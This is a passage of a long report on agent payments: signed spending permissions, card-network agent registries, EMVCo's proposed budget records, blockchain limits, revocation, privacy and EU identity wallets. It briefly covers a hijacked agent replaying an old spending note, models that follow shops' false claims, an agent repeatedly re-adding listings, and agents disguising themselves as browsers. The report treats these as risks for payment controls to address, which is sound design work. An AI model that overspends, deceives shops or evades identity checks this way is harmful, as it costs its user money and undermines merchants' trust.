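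Programs can enforce the limits on amount, payee and shop, but names, brands, colours and sizes are unenforced descriptions that only give context. If Ana's permission describes the coffee as decaffeinated, the agent can buy an ordinary bag and the chain will still verify, although she would have good evidence for a complaint. According to a draft submitted to the IETF, the limits also do not depend on circumstances at the time of the order. Ana's permission would remain valid, for instance, if she had gone into hospital and nobody was at home to receive the food.

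A lifetime of up to 30 days suits her monthly budget far better than the one-hour mandates in AP2's examples, but it also gives someone who steals the agent key up to a month to use it. Verifiable Intent has a field for a total budget, but somebody still has to add up the orders to enforce it. EMVCo, the card industry's technical body, addresses this problem in a draft framework.

### Pilots and general availability

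The networks' announcements use "enabled", "live" and "available" to mean different things. Visa and its partners had completed hundreds of agent purchases by December 2025, according to Payment Expert (2026). Visa predicted that millions of consumers would buy through agents by the 2026 holiday season. Meta's figures for Muse make that prediction plausible, but they don't show how many of Muse's purchases, if any, used Visa's protocol.

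On 2 July 2026 Visa announced the first live purchases by AI agents on several European merchants' own websites, after earlier tests on controlled storefronts, as Payment Expert's *Visa to make agentic payments available to European merchants* (2026) reported from the company's forum in Paris. The merchants included the travel site lastminute.com and the retailer Frasers, and they took part through the Trusted Agent Protocol and Visa's directory, according to Intelligent CISO. Retail Systems' *Visa takes agentic commerce live with European banks and merchants* reported that more than 30 European card issuers, including Barclays and HSBC UK, had completed live purchases. That count does not show how widely the system is used, because each issuer could have completed only one purchase.

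Elsewhere Visa is still preparing banks. In April it extended its Agentic Ready programme from Europe to Asia Pacific and Latin America. More than 50 partners joined in Asia Pacific, where Visa says card issuers test purchases by agents in a controlled environment during the first phase.

Mastercard's reach is nominally wider. Agent Pay covered all its US cardholders by November 2025, according to Eco, after a pilot with Citi and U.S. Bank. In *Europe is building the foundations for trusted agentic commerce*, Mastercard reports that all its European card issuers are enabled "at a network level". The purchases European banks have announced were controlled, with passkeys confirming the cardholder. Danske Bank's purchase, which Birch mentions, was Denmark's first payment made entirely by an agent. Santander planned further testing after its pilot in March. An agent can in principle pay with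 an enabled card, but Ana still needs a registered agent and a shop that will admit it, so most European shoppers cannot yet simply use Agent Pay.

### Know your agent

"Know your customer" rules require banks to verify their customers' identities. Zhuoqun Bian, who runs Ant Group's business-technology arm, argued in a September speech that banks now also need to know who each agent is, whom it belongs to and who authorised it. *Know your agent* (Gordon, 2026) reports the speech and a note from the International Monetary Fund, which explains that banks are uneasy because an agent may answer the same request differently each time, while payment systems depend on predictable rules and clear accountability.

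So far each network does its own checks. An agent provider whose customers pay with Visa, Mastercard and Asian digital wallets may have to register the same agent three times. On 10 September, Ant International (2026), which connects more than 50 such wallets and banking apps, announced joint work with Visa and Mastercard on a know-your-agent framework to reduce this duplication. It has three parts:

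- *Traceability.* Each agent has a link to a verified operator, cardholder or organisation.
- *Certification.* Each agent goes through an assessment against shared security and behaviour requirements.
- *Monitoring.* The networks keep evaluating agents by their identity and their transactions.

Traceability is the easiest of these to provide, because it needs little more than reliable company records. Certification is harder, because the provider can change the model after the assessment. Even so, shoppers could learn something from a good test that they can't find out for themselves. Louck and colleagues found that some models rarely follow a shop's false claims and others usually do. Both kinds would look the same in a directory that recorded only the provider and the key. Monitoring could detect changes after certification, though it would probably miss a shop that steers each household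 towards a bag of coffee costing $8 more.

The framework is currently an agreement to work together. The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026) reports that each company will keep its own approval and risk processes, so Mastercard could still refuse an agent that Visa had accepted. The companies will begin in Singapore, on an industry platform convened by the country's central bank. They also start from different methods. FX News Group's *Ant International introduces open-sourced Agentic Mobile Protocol* reports that Ant's existing protocol gives each agent a trust rating that controls how much it may do unsupervised. Ant keeps the rating method proprietary.

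### The FIDO Alliance's work

The FIDO Alliance's payments working group is trying to agree on a standard format for permissions. The alliance now has both Google's AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. Nishant Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, describes AP2 as the layer that defines and communicates a shopper's consent, and Verifiable Intent as the layer that proves it. In practice the two overlap more than that, because AP2's mandates are signed and already serve as evidence.

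Kaushik worries that separate protocols will represent the same consent in different ways. If "up to $80" includes delivery in one format and excludes it in another, a signature that verifies in both systems will permit different orders in each. The working group will also have to decide whether a common standard keeps AP2's option for an agent provider to sign on the user's behalf. Keeping it would include shoppers who have no suitable credential from a bank, but would give up the main advantage of Verifiable Intent.

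FIDO had no finished standard in September. That month, its chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, wrote for the World Economic Forum that the central pieces still had to be developed. They included a phishing-resistant way for users to authorise agents, a way for shops and banks to verify that authorisation, and limits that a user can revoke at any time.

### A responsible party or a gatekeeper

The networks' best argument for registration is that it gives a shop someone to hold responsible. When Muse kept putting The RealReal's listings back in a cart, a signature on each request would have shown the site whose agent was doing it. The site could then have complained to Meta, and to the network if Meta did nothing. A provider removed from the directory loses access to every shop that relies on it, so it has a strong reason to behave well. Mastercard makes a similar case to banks. Brice van de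 Walle, one of its European executives, told Payment Expert that agents join under defined standards while card issuers keep "full visibility and control over every transaction".

A directory entry lets Northside identify the company responsible for an agent, but it doesn't oblige that company to refund a $290 loaf. Mastercard also leaves dispute resolution out of the scope of Verifiable Intent. Northside may have no contract with Ana's agent provider, and would then depend on the card network to enforce the network's rules.

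Birch welcomes the networks' schemes but calls them "scheme-level answers for card payments". They show that an agent has registered with a network. He argues that, on their own, they do not give a shop portable and legally recognised proof of who the principal is and what the principal has authorised. He is right about the Trusted Agent Protocol, where the agent speaks for Ana, but only partly right about Verifiable Intent, because there Ana signs her own limits and Mastercard intends the format to work with other payment networks too.

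The identity company Prove makes a narrower, stronger criticism. It accepts that Verifiable Intent and AP2 establish what an agent may spend and do, but argues that they do not establish whom the agent acts for or whether the business at the other end is legitimate. Prove sells identity checks, so it has an interest in finding this gap, but the gap does exist in Ana's wine purchase. The first layer of her chain contains an email address and four digits of a card number, and neither would prove to Northside that she is over 21.

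Visa calls its protocol open, and anyone can read how to sign a request, but Visa decides whose key enters its directory. Birch notes that Mastercard lets only registered agents transact. Shikiar argues that no single company should try to vouch for who is behind every agent's purchase. Having two card networks with separate directories is only a modest improvement on having one.

The networks can reasonably refuse to let unknown software use their cards. It is harder to justify shops using the networks' lists to decide which agents may view their sites at all. A shop that blocks every unlisted agent would turn away one that pays by bank transfer and so has no reason to register with a card network. It would also block an agent that a student wrote only to compare grocery prices. Such a policy also gives agents a reason to pass themselves off as ordinary browsers, the practice at issue in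 *Amazon v. Perplexity*.

Web Bot Auth itself doesn't require this. A shop could accept a signature from an unlisted key, let that agent browse slowly, and require registration only at the checkout. The separate tags for browsing and paying already let shops make that distinction. But a small grocer will probably use whichever rule its content delivery network supplies, so the default settings at companies such as Cloudflare matter a lot.

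People who run their own agents have the most to lose. The know-your-agent framework would let a cardholder be the verified party behind an agent, so it seems that someone like Ana could register software on her own computer. She would still have to get it certified, and she would pay the full cost herself to save a few dollars on groceries, whereas Meta can spread that cost over ten million users.

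## Spending limits that last: EMVCo's proposed record of consumer intent

Ana can sign a permission that caps her agent's spending at $300 a month, and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent has a field for such a cap. But the signed text doesn't change as the agent spends, so a shop that checks the signature learns the limit but not how much of it the agent has already used.

Suppose the agent places four orders in one month:

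| Date | Shop | Amount | Total for the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3rd | Northside | $70 | $70 |
| 10th | Hill Street | $85 | $155 |
| 17th | Northside | $95 | $250 |
| 24th | Hill Street | $80 | $330 |

The fourth order takes Ana $30 over her limit, although Hill Street has done nothing wrong. The permission is genuine and still in force, and the $80 order is far below $300. Hill Street couldn't detect the overspending by adding up its own sales to the agent, because they come to only $165. The agent spent the other $165 at Northside. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* uses almost the same example, a $300 grocery budget that a fourth purchase exceeds, to explain why a valid card credential doesn't show whether the agent should make a particular purchase.

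To catch the overspending, somebody has to apply a rule that includes the earlier orders:

`approve only if (spent so far + new order) ≤ limit`

The agent could carry the missing number itself, but a hijacked agent could show a shop an old total. Each shop would sign a note of the new total, and the agent would be expected to show the latest note to the next shop, but the signatures on old notes would stay valid. On the 24th, a hijacked agent could show Hill Street the $155 note from the 10th and hide the $250 one. Hill Street signed the $155 note and has no record of a later sale, so it would calculate a new total of $235 and accept the order.

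Ana could also sign four permissions of $75, each good for one order. Together they can't exceed $300, so nobody has to keep a running total. But they would have blocked her orders of $85 and $95, which were within her monthly limit, and somebody would still have to record which permissions the agent had used.

A monthly limit therefore needs a record that changes with every order and that the agent can't alter. Suppose $250 has been spent and the agent sends $40 orders to Northside and Hill Street within the same second. Both shops see a total of $250, calculate $290 and accept, so the month ends at $330. To prevent this, the record keeper has to check and update the total in one indivisible step, much as the eBay verifier did with its single-use numbers. If Northside's request came first, it would reserve $40 and leave $10, so Hill Street's would fail. If Northside then ran out of stock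 and cancelled, the $40 would become available again.

### EMVCo's draft framework

On 1 September, EMVCo (2026) published a draft framework for card payments that need a lasting permission, such as recurring purchases and purchases under a cumulative budget. It proposes "Intent Services", a shared layer through which payment companies and shops could register, reference, retrieve and manage what a consumer has authorised, before, during and after a payment. The draft outlines each party's role, the data fields for registering a permission, the information that tracks its life cycle and current state, and the ways an authorised party can retrieve it.

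For Ana's groceries, the four operations might work like this:

1. *Register.* When Ana approves the $300 budget, her wallet sends it to the service, which creates a record and returns a reference number.
2. *Reference.* Her agent includes that number with each payment, so that the card issuer can tell which permission the payment belongs to.
3. *Retrieve.* Before approving the $80 order, the card issuer looks up the record, finds that only $50 is left and refuses.
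4. *Manage.* The service adds each completed order to the total, subtracts refunds, and changes the record if Ana pauses, alters or cancels the permission.

On the 24th, just before the fourth order, the record could look like this (an illustration, not EMVCo's own format):

```
reference     7f3a91c2
limit         $300 per calendar month
status        active
spent         $250
reserved      $0
history       1st   Ana registers the permission
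              3rd   +$70
              10th  +$85
              17th  +$95
```

EMVCo intends the shared record to complement Verifiable Intent, which would prove what Ana signed, while the record would track what has happened since. The record would also give everyone one place to settle what her instructions mean. If the agent orders on the 31st and Northside charges the card on the 2nd, two honest companies could count the order in different months. Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question* (2026) gives a harder example, an instruction to renew software subscriptions unless the price goes up more than 10%. Someone has to keep an earlier price for comparison, either the previous one or the original. If a $100 subscription rises by 10% at each renewal, an agent that compares each price with the previous one never stops to ask, even though the subscription costs $161 after five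 renewals. An agent that compares each price with the original asks at the second renewal.

Clinton Allen, who chairs EMVCo's task force on agent payments, worries that the many existing and emerging protocols will fragment the market. EMVCo is in a better position than most to prevent this, because American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard, UnionPay and Visa own it. A budget record that all six accepted could cover an agent's purchases on different cards in the same month. It wouldn't cover bank transfers or other payments outside the card system.

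The total includes only purchases reported to the service, so if the issuer of one of Ana's cards doesn't take part, purchases on that card are missing. If the service goes down, card issuers would have to either refuse orders from every agent with a budget, or approve them without knowing the total and correct it afterwards. For groceries, approving small orders and counting them later is probably better, but then the $300 is no longer a strict limit.

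Adopting Intent Services would be voluntary, and EMVCo is still some way from publishing a specification. It began this work publicly in November 2025, according to its *Agentic Payments and Digital Payment Credentials*. EMVCo's list of specifications shows that member organisations received a draft on 22 July 2026 and had two weeks to comment. The public consultation ran until 30 September. Two days later, PYMNTS still described the services as proposed, and EMVCo doesn't seem to have published a revised draft or a specification since.

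The next steps may take a while. In Digital Transactions' *EMVCo’s Effort to Reinforce Trust in Card-Based Agentic Commerce* (2026), Eric Grover, a payments consultant, welcomes the effort but calls technical agreement among competing networks "notoriously slow and highly political". The gap of almost five years between versions 2.3 (October 2021) and 2.4 (July 2026) of EMVCo's payment token specification supports his view, although there was less urgency to revise a specification already in use.

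### Keeping the total at the card issuer

Ana's card issuer already adds up her payments, because it has to know when she reaches her credit limit. It could keep a second total for her agent. The agent would pay with a payment token that no one else can use, and the card issuer would refuse any payment that took the token's monthly total above $300. Neither grocer would need new software, and both grocers' payment requests would go to the same account. The card issuer could reserve money as it approved each request, so two orders placed in the same second could not together exceed the limit.

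This works best if the agent uses only one card. In late October, PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026) reported that Mastercard wants agents to use tokenised versions of the cards consumers have chosen, which would preserve their payment preferences and rewards. The bank that issued the card would also still keep count of the spending. If Ana's agent used one bank's card at Northside and another's at Hill Street, each bank would count only $165 and approve every purchase.

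A card issuer that can't see the basket can enforce "$300 at these two grocers" but not "$300 on groceries". It also can't count payments it doesn't process, such as those the agent makes with a gift card. If the agent uses the card number that Ana had already saved in her Northside account, the issuer processes the payment but can't tell that the agent placed the order and not Ana. EMVCo may later develop "Agentic Transaction Indicators", which would help by marking a payment as an agent's.

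The token's total can also lag behind actual spending. When a bank's systems are down, the card network can approve some payments on its behalf and report them later. A household could tolerate occasionally going $20 over its limit.

### Keeping the total in a blockchain contract

*Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (Acharya, 2025) proposes keeping both the total and the money on a blockchain. Its design, TIVA, relies on a smart contract, a program that every computer in the blockchain's network runs in the same way, so no single company can overrule the result. The contract holds the user's funds, and the agent must request each payment through it.

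Acharya's example is an agent that may spend up to 10 USDC a day on cloud services and needs its user's approval for anything more. (USDC is a digital currency that trades at about a dollar.) Ana's version would need a monthly total and a list of shops:

```
when the agent asks to pay amount A to shop S:
    refuse if the agent's signature fails
    refuse if Ana has revoked the permission
    refuse if S is not on her list
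    refuse if spent_this_month + A > 300
    otherwise pay S and add A to spent_this_month
```

The contract handles requests one at a time. If two $40 orders arrive together when $50 is left, it pays one, updates the total spent to $290 and refuses the other. A refusal is also harder to get around than under Intent Services, where a card issuer could fail to consult the record, because the money can't leave until the contract releases it.

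But the contract has no more information about groceries than the bank does. It can check the amount and the address that receives the money. Acharya also lets users sign a permission for one specific purchase, such as up to three units of a product at $100 each. The contract would compare the payment with those terms, but it would have to rely on information from the agent or the shop about what was delivered.

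A thief who steals the agent's key could spend what remains of Ana's standing budget, because she approves the rules once and every later payment needs only the key and enough money under the limit. If $50 is left, the thief could spend it at her two grocers. Acharya argues that a stolen key gives a thief no authority without the user's signature. That may be true when the user signs each purchase individually, if the thief doesn't find the signed permission stored with the key.

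TIVA is still a design, and Acharya leaves building a prototype and measuring its speed and fees to later work. The grocers would also have to accept digital currency, and the contract can't reverse a payment after releasing it.

| | EMVCo's Intent Services | Token from the card issuer | TIVA contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments in the total | Card payments that participants report | Payments with that token | Payments from that contract |
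| Information available | Ana's instruction, or the parts she registers | Shop, amount and time | Payee's address, amount and time |
| Missing from the total | Cards whose issuers don't take part, bank transfers | Other cards, bank transfers | All card payments and bank transfers |
| Who refuses an excess payment | A card issuer or shop that checks the record | The card issuer | The contract |
| State of development | Draft framework | Extends existing card systems | Design without a prototype |

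For someone like Ana, with one main card and two grocers, a limit at the card issuer is probably enough and would be the easiest to introduce. Intent Services are more useful if an agent uses several cards, or if a permission depends on more than the amount spent. The contract suits agents that already pay in digital currency, where there is no bank to track the total spent.

### Withdrawing permission

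On the 20th, Ana decides to stop using the agent. Shops that haven't heard will still accept its orders.

Short expiry times are the simplest protection. Ana's wallet could issue a permission that lasts 24 hours and replace it every morning. When she cancels, the wallet stops issuing new ones, and the last one expires within a day, so nobody has to notify a shop. A one-hour lifetime would shorten the wait, but her phone would have to be on and connected whenever the agent shopped. The daily permissions must also share one running total. If each had its own $300 limit, the agent could spend $9,000 in a 30-day month.

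The other common method is a published status list. The World Wide Web Consortium's standard version is a string of zeros and ones, with one position for each credential. Ana's permission might be number 48,213. When she cancels, whoever maintains the list changes that position from 0 to 1 and signs the new list. Northside downloads the whole list and looks up her position, so the list's publisher can't tell which customer the shop is checking. To protect that privacy, the standard requires at least 131,072 positions. But if Northside downloads a new list only once an hour, it may accept an order up to an hour after Ana has cancelled. A single digit also can't record the $250 she has spent, so a status list doesn't replace a running total.

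Under TIVA, Ana would record the cancellation on the blockchain, where the contract checks for it before every payment. The cancellation would take effect only once the network added it to the chain, which takes seconds or longer, although Acharya describes it as instant. On many public blockchains, a thief who saw the cancellation waiting could offer a higher fee to have a payment processed first. The monthly limit would still apply to that payment.

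Orders already under way are harder to handle. Suppose Ana cancels the agent's permission at 10:00. If the agent is still filling a basket, the shop or the card issuer can refuse the order when it arrives. If Northside accepted an order at 9:50, the permission was still valid then, and the shop may already have packed the vegetables. Withdrawing the permission shouldn't undo that sale. Ana would have to cancel the order under the shop's usual rules, as she would if she had placed it herself.

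Cancelling the payment token can make this worse. Suppose Northside sends the vegetables on Friday and the coffee on Monday, charging for each when it ships. If the token is cancelled in between, the second charge may fail, leaving Ana with half her order and the shop with unpaid coffee. A better rule would block new orders at once but let the shop collect the amount it had already reserved. The same rule would work for expiry, so a permission that ended at midnight would still cover a delivery the next morning.

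Anyone investigating a complaint has to know what the permission was at 9:50, even if it has since changed. Subscription Insider makes this point about customers who change or revoke an instruction and then dispute a purchase. The record therefore has to keep its old versions and the time of each change. Suppose Ana has spent $250 by the 20th and then lowers her monthly limit to $200. The agent should place no more orders that month, but the $250 was within the limit that applied when she spent it.

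### The privacy cost

AP2 is designed to hide Ana's second shop and her spending ceiling from Northside. A shared record of what she authorised could undo much of that privacy, depending on what it contains and who can read it.

Card networks and banks already know where Ana shops, when, and how much she spends. They would also learn from her instructions what she plans to buy and the most she would pay. That information would be very useful to sellers, since a software company that could read "renew unless the price goes up more than 10%" would have good reason to raise the price by exactly 10%. A single service holding the instructions of millions of households would also be a target for thieves.

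Limiting shops to a yes or no would help, but a shop could still work out Ana's remaining budget by asking repeatedly. If Northside could ask freely whether the agent may spend a given amount, it could start at $150, go up or down depending on the answer, and find the budget to the nearest dollar in at most nine questions. The service could prevent this by answering only when the agent has signed a request for that amount at that shop. It could also answer only the card issuer, which has to approve the payment anyway.

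EMVCo lists "privacy-preserving interaction models" among its task force's first topics, and the draft lets authorised parties retrieve the record. Privacy depends heavily on who counts as authorised. To stop overspending, a card issuer needs the limit, the total and the status, but not Ana's shopping list or permission to use the record for marketing.

A blockchain exposes different information. Acharya would use zero-knowledge proofs to show that a payment is within a limit without revealing the limit, but in his example outsiders can still see that an agent paid $50 to a particular service. They could also estimate the limit from refusals. If they saw $250 in payments go through and another $80 fail for lack of budget, they would know that the limit was at least $250 and less than $330. Nobody can easily delete that history, even after Ana closes the account.

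A shared record can enforce a monthly total with only a random reference number, the limit, the amount spent and reserved, the status, and a salted hash of the signed instruction. Ana's wallet could keep the instruction and reveal it only if she disputed an order. But a service with only a hash of the instruction can't help companies agree on what it means, which is one of EMVCo's main aims. A few standard fields could settle the common questions, such as whether delivery counts towards the $300 and when the month begins, without recording what Ana eats.

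## The European Digital Identity Wallet: proving facts about the buyer

Suppose Ana lives in an EU country where wine buyers must be 18. Her spending record can show that she has $50 left this month, but Northside Grocers also needs a statement that she is old enough, from someone who knows her age. The most reliable source is usually the state. European Union law now requires every member state to offer an identity wallet, an app that can present such statements to shops and banks.

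The law behind the wallet is eIDAS. According to Birch, the original 2014 regulation made member states recognise one another's electronic IDs for public services and created a common legal framework for electronic signatures. A 2024 revision added the wallet. According to Manaila and Tullis, a government can build a wallet itself, mandate a private company to build one, or recognise an independent provider's certified app.

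The core credential in Ana's wallet comes from the state and contains her name and date of birth. She can add digital versions of other documents, such as a driving licence, a disability certificate or education records. Nobody has to use the wallet, and people can keep using their existing cards and logins.

### Who had met the deadline by early December 2026

Each member state must offer at least one wallet by 24 December 2026, 24 months after the first detailed rules took effect, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*. Nearly every country will miss that deadline. In September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that only three of the 27 members had delivered a wallet. On 2 December, Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reported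 that Gatis Ozols, an official at the Latvian ministry responsible for the wallet, said practically no country would be on time. Latvia now expects to launch in the first half of 2027, and the European Commission is still working on the certification requirements.

These accounts may differ because an app that people can install isn't necessarily a certified wallet with every required function. *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption* (2026), a tracker run by the wallet company iGrant.io, listed three countries in production on 26 October. It marked Denmark and Italy as "Live / Pending", and noted that Denmark's app could prove age and identity but lacked full wallet functions. Romania launched an app called ROWallet, as Liang (2026) reported in *Europe’s digital ID wallets move from pilots to public rollout*, but that doesn't show the app meets the EU's requirements.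 By early December, a few countries had released an app, but it was doubtful that any had fully met the deadline. Germany's wallet, d-you, will be nine days late. It launches on 2 January with around 40 partners, according to Liang's *Germany unveils national EUDI wallet ‘d-you’* (2026).

*Payment Authorisation in EUDI Wallets* (Chandran, Lundin and Padayatti, 2026) says banks and other payment companies must accept the wallet when a customer asks to use it by 24 December 2027. EMVCo's *Use of the EUDI Wallet in EMV 3-D Secure Payment Authentication* gives November 2027, but the December date is exactly three years after the detailed rules took effect. The same duty applies to firms in other listed sectors, such as energy, transport and telecoms. Micro and small firms are exempt. The list doesn't include groceries, so Northside probably has no such duty and would accept the wallet only if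 it wanted to or if another law required proof of age.

### Proving that Ana is an adult

Izertis' *Agentic commerce and digital identity*, an article by a technology company that works on the wallet, predicts that from 2027 people who buy alcohol online will probably have to prove their age with a wallet credential. If Ana is at home and puts two bottles of wine in her basket, the exchange should go roughly like this:

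1. Northside's checkout page shows a QR code that leads to a signed request for one fact, whether the buyer is over 18.
2. Ana scans the code with her phone. Her wallet checks the shop's certificate, which shows who is asking.
3. The wallet displays Northside's name and the fact it wants. Ana approves with her fingerprint or a PIN.
4. The wallet sends the answer.
5. Northside checks the signatures and confirms that the credential issuer hasn't revoked the credential. It can then sell her the wine.

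In simplified form, the two messages contain:

```
REQUEST
  from             Northside Grocers
  wants            over_18
  random number    5d81c7

ANSWER
  over_18          true
  withheld         name, address, date of birth
  signature 1      credential issuer's, over the credential
  signature 2      wallet key's, over 5d81c7 and "Northside Grocers"
```

The second signature stops anyone from reusing the answer at another shop or for another order. Northside already has Ana's name and address because it delivers to her, so the main thing she keeps private is her date of birth. If she collected the wine from a shop and paid cash, she could stay anonymous.

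Anonymity also makes the proof easy to lend. A boy of 16 could fill a basket, send a picture of the QR code to his older sister and have her approve the request on her phone. Northside would receive valid proof of an adult's age but no evidence that the adult was the customer. The shop could also ask for a name and compare it with the account, which would reduce the buyer's privacy, or the courier could check at the door.

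### When the agent shops alone

On Friday morning Ana is at work, and her agent reaches the same checkout page. The agent can read the QR code but can't respond to it, because the private key is on Ana's phone and the wallet's technical framework requires her approval before the wallet presents anything. The Decentralized Identity Foundation objects that this design assumes a human will approve each transaction with Face ID. It argues that the wallet would also need spending limits, restrictions on shops and time limits to let an agent spend up to €50 on groceries in a week.

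The easiest solution to build is a prompt to Ana's phone. Her agent forwards Northside's request as a link, she approves it in her wallet, and the agent completes the order. Current rules appear to allow this, because the request still comes from Northside and Ana still approves it herself. It is less clear whether the agent could request the credential directly in its own chat, which Izertis lists as an open question. Forwarding also lets a stranger send Ana a request from his own checkout. Her wallet would correctly display Northside's name and "over 18", but if she approved it, the wine would go to the stranger. Ana also has to respond before the basket expires, which she may not be able to do if she is in a meeting.

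Approval in advance would avoid the interruption. Ana can't set the wallet to answer every grocer's age request automatically, but she can sign in to her Northside account and prove her age once, and the shop can record that the account belongs to an adult. The wallet's design allows this, though a country's alcohol law might require a new check at each sale or delivery. Adulthood is an unusually convenient fact to store because it stays true. Northside would still need evidence that the agent was ordering for that account, which an ordinary login token could provide. For a household with two regular grocers, this is probably the best solution, and it needs no new standard. It would be tiresome if the agent used a different shop every week, because Ana would have to prove her age at each one.

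Such an agent could instead carry a credential showing that it represents Ana and that she is over 18. Her bank, for example, could check her wallet once and issue a credential tied to the agent's key. The identity industry calls this a derived credential. In *FIDO’s Vision for Passkeys, Digital Identity and AI Agents* (2026), an interview published by the identity company Dock Labs, Andrew Shikiar of the FIDO Alliance predicts that derived credentials will become very common. Existing formats can express them, and a shop that trusts the bank may accept one. But EU rules don't yet define what it means for software to represent a person. According to Izertis, experts are still discussing whether an agent should count as a party that requests data, an intermediary, or a representative with a mandate.

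The law requires the wallet to let Ana make a qualified electronic signature, which has the same legal effect across the EU as a handwritten one. She could use it to sign a document that lists the agent's public key, her two grocers and the $300 limit. The signed document would be strong evidence of what she had authorised. However, grocers' checkouts have no common way of reading such a document, and her signature wouldn't by itself settle whether she was bound by everything the agent then ordered.

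The last possibility is to give the agent its own wallet. The regulation provides wallets for people and organisations, and an agent is neither. But the agent's provider is a company, and the Commission has proposed a separate European Business Wallet for companies. According to slides published by Digdir, Norway's digitalisation agency, the core insight behind business wallets is that business processes "cannot depend on human wallet interaction". With such a wallet, the provider could prove to Northside, without a person tapping a phone, that it ran the agent, but it still couldn't prove Ana's age.

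### Approving payments through the wallet

Article 97 of the EU's payment services directive requires banks to apply strong customer authentication when a payer initiates an electronic payment, a rule the European Banking Authority restates in its guidance. The payer must prove their identity with two independent factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint. For an online payment, the bank must also tie the approval to the amount and the payee.

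The TS12 specification describes how to do this in the wallet. The bank first puts a payment credential in Ana's wallet. EWC (2024), the specification from an earlier pilot, likewise required users to register the wallet with their payment provider before paying. When Ana buys something, the wallet shows her the shop and the amount, she confirms with her fingerprint, and the wallet signs the same data it displayed. Chandran and colleagues call this principle "What You See Is What You Sign". It would prevent the problem in AP2's rabbit example, where the text on the approval screen could differ from the mandates being signed.

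The payment credential identifies the wallet and the card or account, but not Ana. An authenticated payment therefore doesn't prove to the shop who the buyer is. Ana's name and age come from the state's credential.

Banks and payment bodies have disagreed about whether the arrangement satisfies the law. In *EU digital ‘identity-wallet’ for payments*, the Dutch Payments Association doubted that a bank could accept the wallet and still comply with every rule on strong customer authentication. EMVCo now says that the wallet can meet the requirement for online card payments. Chandran and colleagues at iGrant.io report that the company has used TS12 for real payments with Banca Transilvania in Romania. This is better evidence than a laboratory demonstration, but iGrant.io sells the software. Some national wallets may also start without payments, since Ozols said Latvia's would have nothing to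 do with money.

### Whether one approval can cover later purchases

TS12 does let Ana give a single approval, called a payment mandate, for a series of future charges. Unlike an AP2 mandate, which gives authority to an agent, a TS12 mandate lets a shop charge Ana's account, much like a direct debit. It names the shop, the purpose, the period and how often the charges recur, according to iGrant.io's documentation, *Recurring Payment Mandate (TS12)*. Ana could authorise Northside to charge her until the end of the year. Her agent would then place the orders, and Northside would collect the money without needing her fingerprint again.

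This gives Northside more power than Ana intended. The shop decides when to charge, and the screen iGrant.io built for mandates without dates shows Ana "Merchant may charge at any time". Each mandate also covers only one shop, so two mandates wouldn't enforce Ana's $300 total.

The existing legal rules also don't cover payments that an agent decides to make. Shops can collect later charges without new authentication because the shop, not the payer, initiates them. But if Ana's agent decides on Friday to buy coffee, a bank could reasonably conclude that Ana has initiated the payment through her software and must authenticate it. Izertis counts connecting agents to the wallet's payment credentials among the unsolved technical problems.

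Banks may already skip the check for some payments. One exemption covers repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee, which suits subscriptions better than groceries. Another covers payments under €30, up to a cumulative limit. The exemption for trusted payees is the most useful for Ana. She authenticates once to add Northside to her list at the bank, and the bank may then skip the check for later payments to Northside, whatever the amount. The bank doesn't have to offer this exemption, and the agent's spending would need a separate limit. One approval can cover later purchases from a known shop, but European law doesn't yet recognise a general permission for an agent to spend $300 wherever it finds the best price.

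### What WE BUILD and the FIDO Alliance propose

WE BUILD, an EU pilot, is developing and testing 13 business uses of the wallet over 24 months. Dutch and Swedish public bodies coordinate it, according to the Dutch Payments Association's *European WE BUILD pilots with EUDI Wallet launched*. In February 2026 it published a short proposal, *Trusted Identities for AI Agents*, which people from Google, Visa Europe, Bosch and Ericsson also signed. The proposal's example is an agent told to buy shoes of a particular brand and model in size 37, for at most €100 and only from a genuine merchant.

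WE BUILD argues that the European wallets could confirm that the payment credential belongs to the right person, that a given agent acts for that person, and that the shop is real. The payer's agent and the shop's agent could then authenticate each other before any money moved. This would help shops that now block agents because they look like bots. It would also protect Ana from a fake grocer, a risk that most of the payment protocols address less. But the proposal is three pages long and doesn't specify a credential that links Ana to her agent. WE BUILD asks the EU to bring interested parties together to form a strategy, standards bodies to set up working groups on wallets and agents, and regulators to favour pilots over new rules.

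A WE BUILD working group on shopping agents will work out the details and report to the Commission. Its first meeting in person, at Amazon's offices in Amsterdam, included Google, Visa and Mastercard. The group discussed an agent that buys food and drink for a party of 20 within a budget, which raised the problem of alcohol. The Paypers' *Closing the AI agent identity gap*, an interview with the Siros Foundation, acknowledges that no European initiative really leads on identity for agents and that WE BUILD comes closest. One of WE BUILD's coordinators has a Siros address, so this assessment comes from people close to the project.

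The FIDO Alliance's *Accelerating Digital Identity & Payments at Scale* (2026) announces a certification programme for wallets, so that a shop can trust a credential without examining the wallet that holds it. The alliance also plans a way for wallets to check that a website asking for data is legitimate, and it wants people to be able to delegate their credentials as well as present them. For agent payments, Kaushik suggests reusing this work on credential formats and certification.

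FIDO has chosen to focus on the person behind the agent. In the Dock Labs interview, Shikiar argues that a shop should rely less on trust in the agent than on a chain of evidence that leads back to an accountable person and what that person authorised. Asked whether the user or the platform should give an agent its identity, he said both, because a shop may not believe a user's unsupported claim that some software is hers. This division makes sense for Ana's wine purchase, because the state can confirm her age and the agent provider can confirm which software is hers, but neither can confirm both. FIDO is still writing the certification requirements, so it can't yet certify a wallet for this purpose.

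### How much legally recognised proof is worth

Birch argues that Europe's identity system could supply the legally recognised proof that he finds missing from the card networks' schemes. He says a merchant wants to know that the customer is real, is over 18, lives at the stated address, holds this payment credential and agreed to this purchase. The wallet is well suited to proving the first four, including age, which Mastercard's Verifiable Intent does not prove. But it can show that Ana agreed to a purchase only if she approved it on her phone, so Birch's claim is much stronger on her identity than on her agent's authority.

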